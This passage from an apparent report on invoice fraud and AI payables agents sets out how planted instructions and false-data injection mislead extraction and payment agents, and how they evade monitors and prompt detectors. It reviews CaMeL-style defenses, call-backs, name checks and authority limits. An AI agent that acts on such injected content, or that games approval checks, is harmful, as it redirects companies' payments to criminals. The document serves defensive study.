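2. It may try to obey the printed line, but it has no email tool and no field for a message. The most it can do is fill in a field wrongly.
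3. Ordinary code checks the formats. The account number passes because the criminal's account is real.
4. The code compares the other fields with the purchase order and the goods receipt, which agree.
5. If the payment program uses the extracted account number, it sends $48,200 to the criminal.

The extractor couldn't send money or email, but the theft didn't require this. The extractor read the page correctly and passed on a false account number in a valid format. The printed line had no effect on the theft.

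The extractor's output fields must be chosen carefully, because a free-text "notes" field lets an instruction through to whichever model reads the notes next. Even a yes-or-no field is risky if it reports whether the supplier's bank details have changed, since the sender can influence the answer and perhaps avoid a review. Ordinary code should make that check by comparing the account number with the supplier master file.

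### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, adds a record of each value's origin to the two-model design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program. For a request to pay all matching invoices, the program might read each invoice, look up its order, compare the two and pay if they match. An invoice can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps to the program.

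While the program runs, the software labels each value with its sources. A value computed from others inherits all of theirs:

sources(f(a, b)) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b).

Labels usually record both whether an outsider could have influenced a value and who may see it, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Before any sensitive tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The food company's policy could require a payment's account number to come from the supplier master file. The account number on the carton invoice is labeled "invoice", so the software would refuse the payment and send the exception to a clerk.

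Applied strictly, the rule would also block legitimate payments. The program looks up the supplier's record by the name on the invoice, so the account number it retrieves from the master file also gets the label "invoice". The company therefore has to make an exception for that lookup. An outsider could then influence which approved supplier gets the money, but couldn't introduce a new account.

Labels also have to stay attached to the data when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the database summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

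The proposed fix passes outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the separate channel. A payables system that passes an invoice from an extraction agent to a payment agent should likewise send the account number as a labeled value, not as part of a sentence.

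### Security and the work that still gets done

These designs stop most attacks that work by giving the model orders, but they also stop a lot of legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL, with and without its policies, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with the paper's own agent, Randori. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan partway through.

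| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | No defense | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, probably because it fixes its program before reading anything. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let few attacks through. FIDES also stopped every AgentDojo attack when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies, but some attacks worked when they turned the policies off.

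CaMeL's successors complete more tasks partly by refusing more selectively. Randori's planning model can specify in advance that a task may use certain outside data. ROPE uses the user's request to set a separate rule for each sensitive part of a tool call, such as the payee. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's protected records. Ordinary code then checks for an exact match, so rewording a planted instruction can't get a disallowed account number accepted.

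Errors in the software can undermine these guarantees. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer text. They wrote Randori in a language whose data-tracking rules they had proved sound using computer-checked proofs. A company buying such a product should ask how the vendor tested the tracking, since one tracking error can let a criminal's account number through.

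### False information that follows the rules

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. This is very similar to paying an invoice. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, so the agent followed the user's instruction but used the wrong details. CaMeL's developers had recorded the same failure and placed it outside the threats their system was meant to stop.

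Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested false data more systematically in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their attacks contain no instructions. In one example, part of an email's body imitates the format of the mailbox record around it, so the model treats it as a second email from a trusted sender. A remark on an invoice could similarly imitate the result of a supplier lookup.

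They ran 935 attacks that gave orders and 108 that supplied false data against agents using GPT-5.2. Orders succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defense and at most 0.7% under any defense. False data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defense. The detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 108 false-data attacks. A monitor that checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request allowed 94 of them, because the agent was still doing the task its user had set.

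With CaMeL's two-model design but no policies, 25.0% of the false-data attacks still succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped all of these attacks but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

Separating the models therefore stops instructions hidden in a document from being carried out, but it doesn't stop the document from supplying false information. A strict policy on sources can keep a false value out of a payment, but only by refusing every value from the same source, including true ones. In one of the ordinary tasks in the ROPE study, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, even though the bill was genuine and there was no attack.

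ROPE assumes that a message from an authenticated sender comes from that sender, which is false once a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox. If a clerk then tells the agent to pay the packaging supplier using the details in the supplier's latest email, ROPE could accept the criminal's account number.

The supplier master file is a better source, but only if the company controls what goes into it. Ma and colleagues prove that protected records stay trustworthy as long as the system checks each new entry at least as strictly as any later use of it. An agent breaks this condition if it fills in a new supplier's bank account from an invoice with no further check.

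### Exceptions, notes and supplier queries

A separated design is well suited to matched invoices from known suppliers because the steps are always the same, the fields are few, and the account number is already on file. A payables department also has few sensitive actions, so its staff could write and review the policies by hand. The heavy losses in these benchmarks may therefore overstate what the department would lose on routine invoices, though none of the studies measured this in a working payables department.

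Ordinary software already handles many routine invoices. An agent is most useful when a delivery arrives short, a supplier explains a surcharge in a long email, or someone asks why an invoice is still unpaid. In these cases, the right next step depends on what an outsider has written. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE refused a tool call, 83 failed because the legitimate value appeared only in text that an outsider could have written.

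The company could try to plan for every case in advance, but such plans grow quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to open-ended computer tasks, where plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo tasks. The company could instead let the agent decide as it reads, but this gives the sender more influence. In *AutoDojo*, revised attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the document.

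Free text is hard to control even when the agent may write only to approved people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system allows email at all, a planted instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. Across all its tests with fixed attacks, ROPE let 51 through. In 21 of these, the harmful content went to an acceptable destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In another 23, it was in the agent's reply to its own user, which involves no tool call for the software to block. The invoice email that Barracuda described was meant to work the same way, by putting a false task in the assistant's summary.

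Asking a person to confirm each doubtful step recovers some of the lost work, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests. The requests can also mislead. When Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents, the agents asked for approval, but their explanations relied on the false data and made harmful actions look safe. An approver needs to see the supplier's actual words next to the company's own record, not just the agent's account of them.

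A reasonable compromise is to let an agent read exceptions and supplier emails freely but only write drafts. It can suggest a reply or propose a credit note, and a clerk or the separated system takes any action. This saves less time than full automation, and a person still has to settle genuine bank changes. If the packaging supplier really moves to a new bank, its next invoice will trigger the same refusal as the criminal's, and someone will have to call the supplier on the number already on file.

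## Checking payee, identity and claim against sources other than the document

Checks against information the sender didn't supply work even if the clerk or the model accepts what the document says. They usually fail because someone has copied information from the document into the record used to check it.

### The master file and the call-back

Under a master-file rule, a company pays only the account it has on file, so a false account number on an invoice can't redirect the payment, whether the number is in plain print, in a PDF's text layer or in altered pixels. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can't redirect the payment either, unless it can edit the file.

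The criminal then has to get the file changed, which a call-back can prevent. Before anyone edits a supplier's bank details, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file and asks whether it has changed banks. The supplier should read out the new account number, because a busy person may just say yes if the employee reads it out. A call-back catches look-alike domains, forged letters and hijacked mailboxes, since a criminal who controls a supplier's email usually can't answer its phone. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the French body that monitors payment fraud, recommends a call-back in case of doubt, especially if the payee has recently announced new bank details.

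Most ways around a call-back involve the phone number. A clerk in a hurry may call the number in the email signature. A criminal may also send a harmless-looking notice of new contact details first and ask for the bank change a month later, when the number on file is already the criminal's. Phone numbers in the master file therefore need the same protection as bank account details. Criminals can also take over a mobile phone line, so calling the supplier's switchboard is safer than calling one employee's mobile.

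The law firm Adams and Reese warns in *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* that voice cloning may weaken checks that rely on recognizing a voice. This is a serious problem for incoming calls like the one Baltimore received, but much less so when the company places the call, because the criminal would also have to be on the other end of the line.

A new supplier has no trusted number on file, so the company has to get one elsewhere, such as from an official company register or the colleague who chose the supplier.

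Call-backs take little staff time because they are needed only when a supplier's bank details change, not for every invoice. If a company has 2,000 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, it makes 100 calls a year. At 20 minutes each, the calls take about 33 hours. The false alerts from the injection detector in the earlier example took about 17 hours a month.

### Invoices without a purchase order

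The three-way match catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered or that weren't delivered in full, and invoices that charge more than the agreed price. It can't check bills for rent, electricity, legal fees, subscriptions or urgent repairs if the company has no purchase order for them. The fake ServiceNow and coaching invoices were for purchases of this kind.

The company can check some of these bills against other records. It can compare rent with the lease, a subscription with the contract and its renewal date, and an electricity bill with the meter reading, or at least with earlier bills. For repairs, it can approve a yearly limit for each supplier and subtract every invoice from it. For a consultant's hours, the best available check may be to ask the employee who ordered the work. Accounts payable should contact that employee through the company directory, because a reply to a forwarded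 conversation may reach only the criminal.

The match also fails as a check if the records it compares aren't independent. A clerk with an unmatched invoice may create the missing purchase order afterwards by copying the supplier, quantity and price from the invoice, so the match only compares the invoice with its own data. An agent told to clear exceptions could do the same. Software can catch this by ignoring purchase orders created after the invoice arrived. It's harder to catch an employee who relies only on the invoice to confirm that a service was delivered.

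### Bank checks on the payee's name

Banks have traditionally sent transfers by account number without checking the name the payer typed. The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee add that check before the money is sent. The payer's bank sends the name and number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its customer record. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the EU service returns one of four results: match, close match, no match, or verification not possible. For a close match, the payer sees the account holder's actual name.

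Both services are now widespread. In the UK, more than 320 organizations offer the check and complete over 2 million checks a day, covering more than 99% of payments through the main fast-transfer system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. In the EU, banks have had to offer the check for euro transfers since October 9, 2025. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) reports 2,768 participating payment providers in April 2026.

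When a bank checks the payee's name against the account holder's, it catches a criminal who keeps the supplier's name on the invoice but changes the account number to one held in someone else's name. The company has to send the bank the name in its master file. If the software copies the name from the invoice instead, the criminal can print the account holder's real name there, perhaps as the supplier's "collection partner", and the bank will correctly report a match.

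A criminal can also open an account under a matching name, as Rimasauskas did with the Latvian company he called Quanta. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, from a French corporate bank, recommends comparing VAT or company registration numbers, which leave less room for interpretation than names. This would probably have exposed the fraud, because the Latvian company would have had a different registration number from the Taiwanese manufacturer. However, the payee's bank has to support such queries.

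The result is only a warning, and the payer can still go ahead. An employee who has seen many mismatches caused by trading names or abbreviations may well ignore it. EU law also lets business customers opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which is how many payables departments pay. The French observatory notes that the check isn't available for international transfers or those in foreign currencies. The European Payments Council is considering extending it to more countries and currencies in a version planned for November 2027.

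Since May 2026, payment firms in France have used a national file, run by the Banque de France, to share the numbers of accounts they suspect of fraud. This lets a bank recognize an account that another bank's customer has already reported, as the FBI recognized the account from the Missouri case when the Oregon city's money went to it. The file won't help with a newly opened account, because no one will have reported it yet.

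### Fraud figures since the name checks began

UK data cover the longest period. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, lists eight types of scam in which victims make the transfer themselves. In four of them, the fraudster redirects a payment, for example by impersonating a supplier, a chief executive or the victim's bank. In the other four, the payee is dishonest from the start, as when a seller takes the money and sends nothing. The last two rows show the total losses for each group.

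| UK losses | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate scams, business accounts | £43.6m | £28.0m | −36% |
| Invoice and mandate scams, personal accounts | £25.1m | £13.3m | −47% |
| All scams that redirect a payment | £220.3m | £139.3m | −37% |
| All scams with a dishonest payee | £200.5m | £437.2m | +118% |

This is roughly the pattern to expect if name checks work. They should help a victim who means to pay a particular supplier, but do little against a dishonest seller who gives the real name on the account. Businesses still lost £28.0 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, an average of about £23,000 across 1,217 cases.

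The figures don't show how much of the fall came from name checks. The regulator dates the service to 2019, and comparable fraud data begin only in 2020, so there are no comparable figures from before the service started. Losses from redirection scams rose to about £284 million in 2021 before they fell. UK Finance thinks public warnings probably explain the drop in scams that impersonate banks and the police, but it gives no cause for the drop in invoice scams. According to Vixio, a regulatory news service, the regulator concluded in 2021 that the name check had prevented an even larger rise in scams but wouldn't be enough alone.

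A rule that has required UK banks to reimburse many scam victims since October 2024 explains part of the more recent trend. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that monthly scam losses over the UK's fast-transfer system were about 21% lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, and it attributes part of the fall to the rule. The evaluation covers consumers, very small businesses and charities, so it is weak evidence about a company the size of the carton buyer. It also didn't assess the name check.

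There is no useful EU result yet, and the 2026 figures will be the first real test. In September 2025, the Banque de France (2025) reported an official expectation that the new check would reduce account-number substitution. Transfers that criminals tricked payers in France into sending to the wrong account rose 62% by value and 276% by number in 2025, but the check was in force for only the last 12 weeks of that year. The Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) also reports that many of the victims were private individuals and that the most common form of manipulation was a call from a fake bank adviser. The police count of fake transfer orders against companies and public bodies fell from 680 cases to 640, while losses rose from €36 million to €43 million.

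*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million checks between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey, 68% of people had noticed the new check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. This is encouraging, but the survey result doesn't separate fraud from simple mistakes such as typing errors.

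### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

Nacha writes the rules for ACH transfers in the United States. Its *Risk Management Topics* sets out new duties to look for payments made under "false pretenses", meaning that someone lied about who they were, whom they represented or who owned the receiving account. The term covers a hijacked supplier mailbox and most impersonation of suppliers, but not fake or nonexistent goods, so an invoice from an invented coaching firm in its own name might fall outside it.

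The rules took effect in two phases. Since March 20, 2026, they have applied to every bank that sends ACH payments and to the largest companies and receiving banks. According to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*, about 175 receiving institutions met the first threshold and handled roughly 70% of the volume received. The second phase removed the volume thresholds on June 19, as ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* confirms. The food company must therefore now have its own procedures for spotting such payments and review them at least once a year. Nacha suggests controls on changes to supplier payment details but doesn't require a particular method, so call-backs are still optional.

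The most important change is probably for receiving banks, which Nacha (2026) says have a role for the first time. A receiving bank knows an account's age and usual activity. It could question a $48,200 business payment into a personal account opened two weeks earlier, delay access to the money or send it back. A criminal can avoid this suspicion by using an established business account with similar turnover.

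The rules don't require anyone to check a payment before processing it, even though Nacha acknowledges that doing so gives the best chance of stopping fraud. They don't require a name check either. They are also too new for official figures on their effect to exist.

### Passport chips, issuer records and identity wallets

For an identity check, the closest equivalent of the master file is the record of the authority that issued the document. Most modern passports carry part of that record in a chip, which a phone can read. The chip stores files D₁, D₂ and so on, containing the holder's details and portrait. It also stores a hash hᵢ of each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents, and the issuing country's digital signature s over all the hashes. The bank's software accepts the files if

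H(Dᵢ) = hᵢ for every file it reads, and Verify(K, (h₁, …, hₙ), s) = true,

where H is the hash function and K is a public key that the software can trace to the issuing country. Changing one letter of the name or one pixel of the portrait changes a hash, and a forger can't produce a new signature without the country's private key.

An exact copy of the files would still pass this test, so many chips also hold a second private key that never leaves the chip. The bank's software can send a random challenge that only the original chip can answer. The bank should then compare the applicant's live face with the portrait from the chip rather than with one from a photographed card, where the applicant supplies both pictures.

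The chip can't show that the person holding the passport is its owner, so a look-alike with a stolen passport may get through. A criminal can also claim that the phone won't read the chip and ask to send a photograph instead, which avoids the chip check if the bank agrees. Many genuine identity documents have no chip, so the bank can't refuse everyone who lacks a readable one. It needs another independent check for these applicants.

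A bank can check an identity document against the issuer's database by sending the document number and personal details to the issuing authority or its service, which confirms whether they match its records. Depending on the service, this can catch an invented number, or a passport that its owner has reported stolen but whose chip still works. If the service compares only text, though, it will approve a forged card that combines a victim's real details with the criminal's photograph.

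A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds identity data signed by the issuer. When a bank requests a name and date of birth, the user approves the request, and the wallet sends the signed data with proof that it comes from the registered device, so the bank doesn't have to read an image. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026. Criminals can still pay people to open accounts with their own wallets, or use forged papers to obtain a wallet if the issuer's checks are weak.

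The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement also recommends strong electronic identification when companies exchange new bank details. This could make a change of bank details much harder to fake, but the company must also check that the identified person is authorized to act for the supplier. Otherwise, a criminal could pass the identity check with a real identity that has no connection to the supplier.

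### Policy records, repairers and signed photographs

An insurer has some information of its own to compare with a claim, and it can ask others for more.

| Check | What it compares | What it catches | How a claimant can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and past-claims records | The item, date and amount with the insurer's own files | Uninsured items, losses before the cover began, repeat claims | Invent damage to an item that really is insured |
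| Confirmation from the repairer or hospital | The bill with the issuer's own copy | Invented bills and increased amounts | Cooperate with a dishonest repairer |
| Signed photograph | The picture with a signature made at the time of capture | Later edits | Stage the damage, or photograph a screen that shows a fake |

Direct confirmation has the same weakness as the call-back. If the adjuster takes the clinic's phone number from the bill, an accomplice of the claimant may answer. The insurer should find the number in an official register or its own list of providers. It can also have the repairer or hospital send the bill directly, so that the claimant never handles it. Neither step addresses inflated bills from real repairers, which may require an independent inspection.

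A photograph can be signed in much the same way as the data on a passport chip. The camera or app calculates a hash of the image, often together with the time, and signs it with a private key. The open C2PA standard lets later software record its edits and sign those too. The signature can prove that nobody has changed the file since the camera made it, but not that the scene was real. If someone photographs a generated picture of a dented car on a good screen, the camera will still sign the photograph.

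Insurers can reduce this problem with their own capture app, which might ask the claimant to film the car while moving around it. They shouldn't treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud, because many phones don't sign pictures and many services remove signatures. Doing so would mostly penalize honest claimants.

### Invoices that arrive as data

A structured electronic invoice is a data file with labeled fields for details such as the supplier's tax number, the quantity and the account to pay. Ordinary software can read it without OCR or a language model. In Peppol, the largest international network for such invoices, each company connects through a service provider called an access point. The supplier's access point looks up the buyer's registered address and delivers the file to the buyer's access point.

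Belgium made e-invoicing compulsory between Belgian businesses on January 1, 2026, with Peppol's format as the standard, according to The Brussels Times' *Big shake-up for Belgian firms as e-invoicing becomes law in 2026*. The Belgian finance ministry's *E-invoicing* says that more than half a million businesses had joined before the deadline, and it announced a three-month tolerance period. That period ended on April 1, except for invoices that buyers issue on a supplier's behalf, according to Deloitte's *E-invoicing in Belgium*. A bill that would also make businesses report invoice data to the tax authorities was still before parliament in late November, and EDICOM's *Belgium* gives 2028 as the proposed start.

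French law requires all businesses to be able to receive electronic invoices from September 1, 2026, and large and midsize businesses to issue them from the same date. Small businesses have until September 2027 to start issuing them. Businesses send the invoices through state-approved platforms, which can exchange them over Peppol. At EU level, electronic invoices become compulsory for most cross-border sales between businesses in July 2030, and member states may require them for domestic sales earlier.

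These systems prevent most attacks that depend on how a page looks. If the buyer's software uses only the structured fields, there are no altered pixels to misread and no text layer that can differ from the visible page. The approver sees a view that the buyer's own software generates from those fields. It is also harder for a stranger to join the network than to send an email.

But the supplier, or whoever controls its account, still fills in the fields. A criminal who gets into the packaging supplier's invoicing software can send a valid electronic invoice with a new account number. VATupdate's *Risk of identity fraud with mandatory e-invoicing via Peppol* (2026) warns that an access point with weak checks could let a fraudster register under another company's name, VAT number or Peppol ID. An invoice from that account would look authentic to the buyer. VATupdate adds that a supplier can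 receive a "successful delivery" status even if the buyer never gets the invoice, which may delay discovery of a fraud.

Peppol invoices can also contain free-text notes, item descriptions and attached PDFs. If a company gives these to a language model, instructions planted in them can reach the model just as they would from a scanned page. For routine invoices, it is safest to have ordinary code read the structured fields and to keep the notes and attachments away from any model that can take actions.

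Criminals can also avoid the network. KPMG's *E-invoicing VAT measures from 1 January 2026* notes that the Belgian e-invoicing duty doesn't apply to companies established elsewhere, even if they are registered for VAT in Belgium. A Belgian payables department will therefore still receive ordinary PDFs from foreign suppliers, and a criminal can pose as one of those suppliers. Or a criminal can let the genuine electronic invoice arrive and then email the buyer to say the bank details in it are out of date.

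### The check that stops the carton invoice

The three-way match passes the carton invoice from the hijacked mailbox, and it would also pass an electronic invoice from the supplier's hijacked invoicing account. A name check would catch the false bank account if it is in someone else's name, but the company pays in dollars by ACH, which doesn't require anyone to compare the payee's name with the account holder's. The receiving bank may notice something odd about the account, possibly after the money has left.

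The master-file rule holds the payment, but a clerk can still copy the new account number into the file, so stopping the fraud depends on the call-back. The clerk phones the number the company recorded when it first took on the supplier, and the supplier says it hasn't changed banks. The company pays the old account, and the supplier learns that someone has access to its mailbox. If the supplier had changed banks, the same call would have given the company the right account number.

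## Setting limits on what a model may approve

The call-back stops the carton invoice only if the food company's agent can't change the supplier master file without it. The harm a misled model can do to a company depends mostly on what the company lets it do. Certavixx Technologies, a company that commented on draft guidance for banks, gives the example of a model that could summarize research, recommend loans to a human underwriter or make payments. The technology is the same in each case but the risks are very different, so Certavixx wants controls to depend on how much authority a firm delegates, how much harm could follow and whether anyone can reverse it.

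### Five levels of authority

For accounts payable, the levels run roughly as follows, from least authority to most.

| What the model may do | Condition it should meet |
|---|---|
| Extract fields from an invoice | The model has no tools, and the software records that each value came from the document |
| Recommend approving or holding the invoice | Someone else decides, and the recommendation can't clear a failed check |
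| Post a matched invoice to the accounts | Ordinary code finds a goods receipt and an order older than the invoice, and both agree with it |
| Pay a known supplier below a limit | The account comes from the master file and hasn't changed recently, and the payment fits every spending limit |
| Change bank details or release a large payment | The model only prepares the action; one employee makes the call-back and another gives the approval |

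Posting an invoice doesn't move money, but many companies run a program that pays every posted invoice on its due date. At these companies, an agent that can post invoices can in effect pay them, so it should meet the conditions for paying.

Changing a supplier's bank details should be subject to the strictest limits because it redirects every later payment to that supplier, even though the change itself moves no money.

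Ordinary code should enforce these conditions, using settings that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, a payables agent could get around them by raising its own payment limit or marking a supplier as "known". In the Grok wallet case, the attacker expanded the wallet's powers just by sending it a token.

### Opening accounts and refusing claims

A bank can use similar levels for KYC. Letting a model read a passport and recommend a decision carries little risk. The model could open an account by itself if the passport's chip passes verification and the applicant's live face matches the portrait. The bank can keep the account's transfer limits low for the first few weeks, because banks often discover false papers only after an account is open. Raising those limits, or replacing the customer's phone number, needs stronger proof.

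For an insurer, the equivalent of a matched invoice is a small claim for an item the policy covers, with a bill that the repairer has confirmed directly. A model could approve that payment. An adjuster should handle large claims and any claim whose evidence comes only from the claimant.

A model's power to refuse bank applications and insurance claims also needs a limit. An honest supplier whose invoice is on hold will usually phone and get paid late, but an honest applicant whom a bank refuses may have nowhere to receive wages, and an honest claimant may have to live with a damaged roof. In the test of generated receipts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine ones. At that rate, an insurer that automatically refused every flagged claim would turn away about 700 of every 10,000 honest claimants who sent one receipt each. A model should therefore be able to send a case to a person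 but not refuse it, and the applicant or claimant should get a reason and another way to prove the facts.

### What a spending limit is worth

A company can estimate how much fraud to expect from automatic payments:

expected monthly loss = N × a × s × (1 − d) × L

- N is the number of documents the company receives in a month.
- a is the share of them that contain an attack.
- s is the chance that an attack gets a payment approved.
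- d is the chance that someone catches the payment in time.
- L is the loss from each success.

Suppose the company receives 20,000 documents, 1 in 10,000 contains an attack, s is 0.2, d is 0.5 and each success costs $50,000. These are invented inputs. The expected loss is

20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $10,000 a month.

That is an average. The company would actually lose nothing in most months and $50,000 about once every five months.

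The hardest input to estimate is probably a, because a company that falls for one of these attacks may record it as ordinary invoice fraud. In tests that can inform s, adaptive attacks with instructions in images worked 12% to 47% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But those tests counted tool calls, and a real payment also has to pass the company's other checks.

If the agent can pay at most $2,000 at a time, L falls to $2,000 and the expected loss to $400. People may look less carefully at small payments, but even if d drops to 0.1, the expected loss is only $720.

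However, a criminal can send 25 invoices for $2,000 each instead of one for $50,000. If each has the same chance of success as the large one, the expected loss is still $10,000. Petrone split orders at Yale in the same way.

The company also needs a limit for each payee over a period, such as $2,000 a month. The software should add up payments by bank account as well as by supplier name, or a criminal could bill under several names and collect the money in one account. A group with many accounts, such as Scripted Sparrow, could still get around this limit. A cap on total automatic payments to all recently added accounts would limit the company's loss in that case.

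### What an approver needs to see

Anything over the limits goes to a person, which helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the software. Because of automation bias, people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have the evidence to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

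Payables clerks do a different job, but it is harder in one way because nothing on the carton invoice shows that the new account belongs to a criminal, whereas someone reading a mammogram can see the evidence against a wrong suggestion in the image.

The approval screen should therefore show the original page, the value the software extracted from it, and the value already on file. Each exposes a different problem:

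- The page can show a printed instruction that the model's summary leaves out.
- If the PDF has a false text layer, the page looks right, and only the extracted account number is wrong.
- If the invoice simply states the criminal's account, the page and the extracted number agree, and only the number on file is different.

The model's summary is useful for finding the right line in a long contract, but it can't replace any of these. A misled model may also repeat the document's false information in its summary, as the coding agents did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

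For the carton invoice, the screen should also show that the new account number came from the invoice and have the clerk enter the result of the call-back, including which number they dialed and who answered. It is harder to enter these details absentmindedly than to click "approve".

A good screening system doesn't help if it produces too many warnings to read. *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, describes a credit union whose software compared the payee's name on each incoming transfer with the name on the account. The software produced hundreds to thousands of warnings a day, some for differences as small as a missing initial. It didn't notify anyone, and employees didn't routinely read the reports. Four of the unread warnings concerned payments that were meant for a steel company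 but went into an individual customer's account.

A company can measure whether its approvers check invoices carefully by putting test invoices with altered bank details into the queue, with a safeguard that stops any real payment, and counting how many they catch. This gives a rough value for d based on its own staff instead of a guess.

### One agent in several roles

Companies have long used separation of duties, which means that no one employee can add a supplier, approve its invoice and send the money. The payments news site PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that a single agent with all of these powers can undo decades of such controls.

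The records may not show the change. A payment log can still list a supplier check, an approval and a release, each with its own timestamp, even if one agent did all three as a single decision after reading the carton invoice.

Using a separate agent for each step doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fraud in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given fraud 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and reads the same invoice, both could miss it close to 20% of the time. Two models from different companies might do better against an instruction printed on the invoice, but if the invoice lists a criminal's account number, both would read it correctly and pass it on.

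The steps should use different information and different permissions. The agent that reads invoices shouldn't be able to edit suppliers, and the program that sends payments shouldn't read invoices. Each agent also needs its own login. If an agent works under the controller's login, it gets all of the controller's permissions, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them approved a payment.

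A small company with only two people in its finance office can have agents extract and post invoice data, leaving one person to make call-backs and the other to release payments. That could separate their duties better than before, when both were busy typing in invoices.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

The company that sent the money usually bears the loss. The payments flagged in the credit union's unread warnings came from Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State that had bought steel from Olympic Steel for over nine years. In October 2018, criminals who had broken into Studco's email system emailed it, posing as Olympic, to announce a new bank account. The message came from Olysteel.net instead of Olysteel.com, and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was in Ohio. Studco didn't verify the change. It sent four payments totaling $558,868.71,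 recovered none of the money and then had to pay Olympic as well.

Studco sued the credit union. The trial court awarded it the full amount because reasonable procedures would have revealed the mismatch at the first payment. In March 2025, the appeals court reversed that decision based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business transactions that Virginia and other states have adopted. Under that article, the receiving customer's bank can rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. It doesn't have to check, and it can rely on the number even if a careful bank would have known about the mismatch. According to the official commentary, it is fair to leave the loss with whoever dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

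Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. An alert about two attempted overseas transfers had led the credit union to investigate the account before Studco's last two payments, which totaled more than $150,000. Wynn thought a court could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch by then. Even so, Studco would have had to recover the money from its own bank, which could then have sought it from the credit union. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

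Under this rule, a bank that never reads its warnings is safer from this kind of claim than one that reads them and does nothing. Nacha's new monitoring duties push receiving banks toward reading them, but it is unclear how much those duties will help a company that sues. It is also unclear how the rule applies when a bank's AI agent reads the warnings, because the court looked for an individual employee who knew about the mismatch.

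If the food company paid the carton invoice to the criminal's account, it would probably be in Studco's position, because it would have supplied the wrong account number, whether a clerk or an agent copied the number from the page.

### Reimbursement in the United Kingdom

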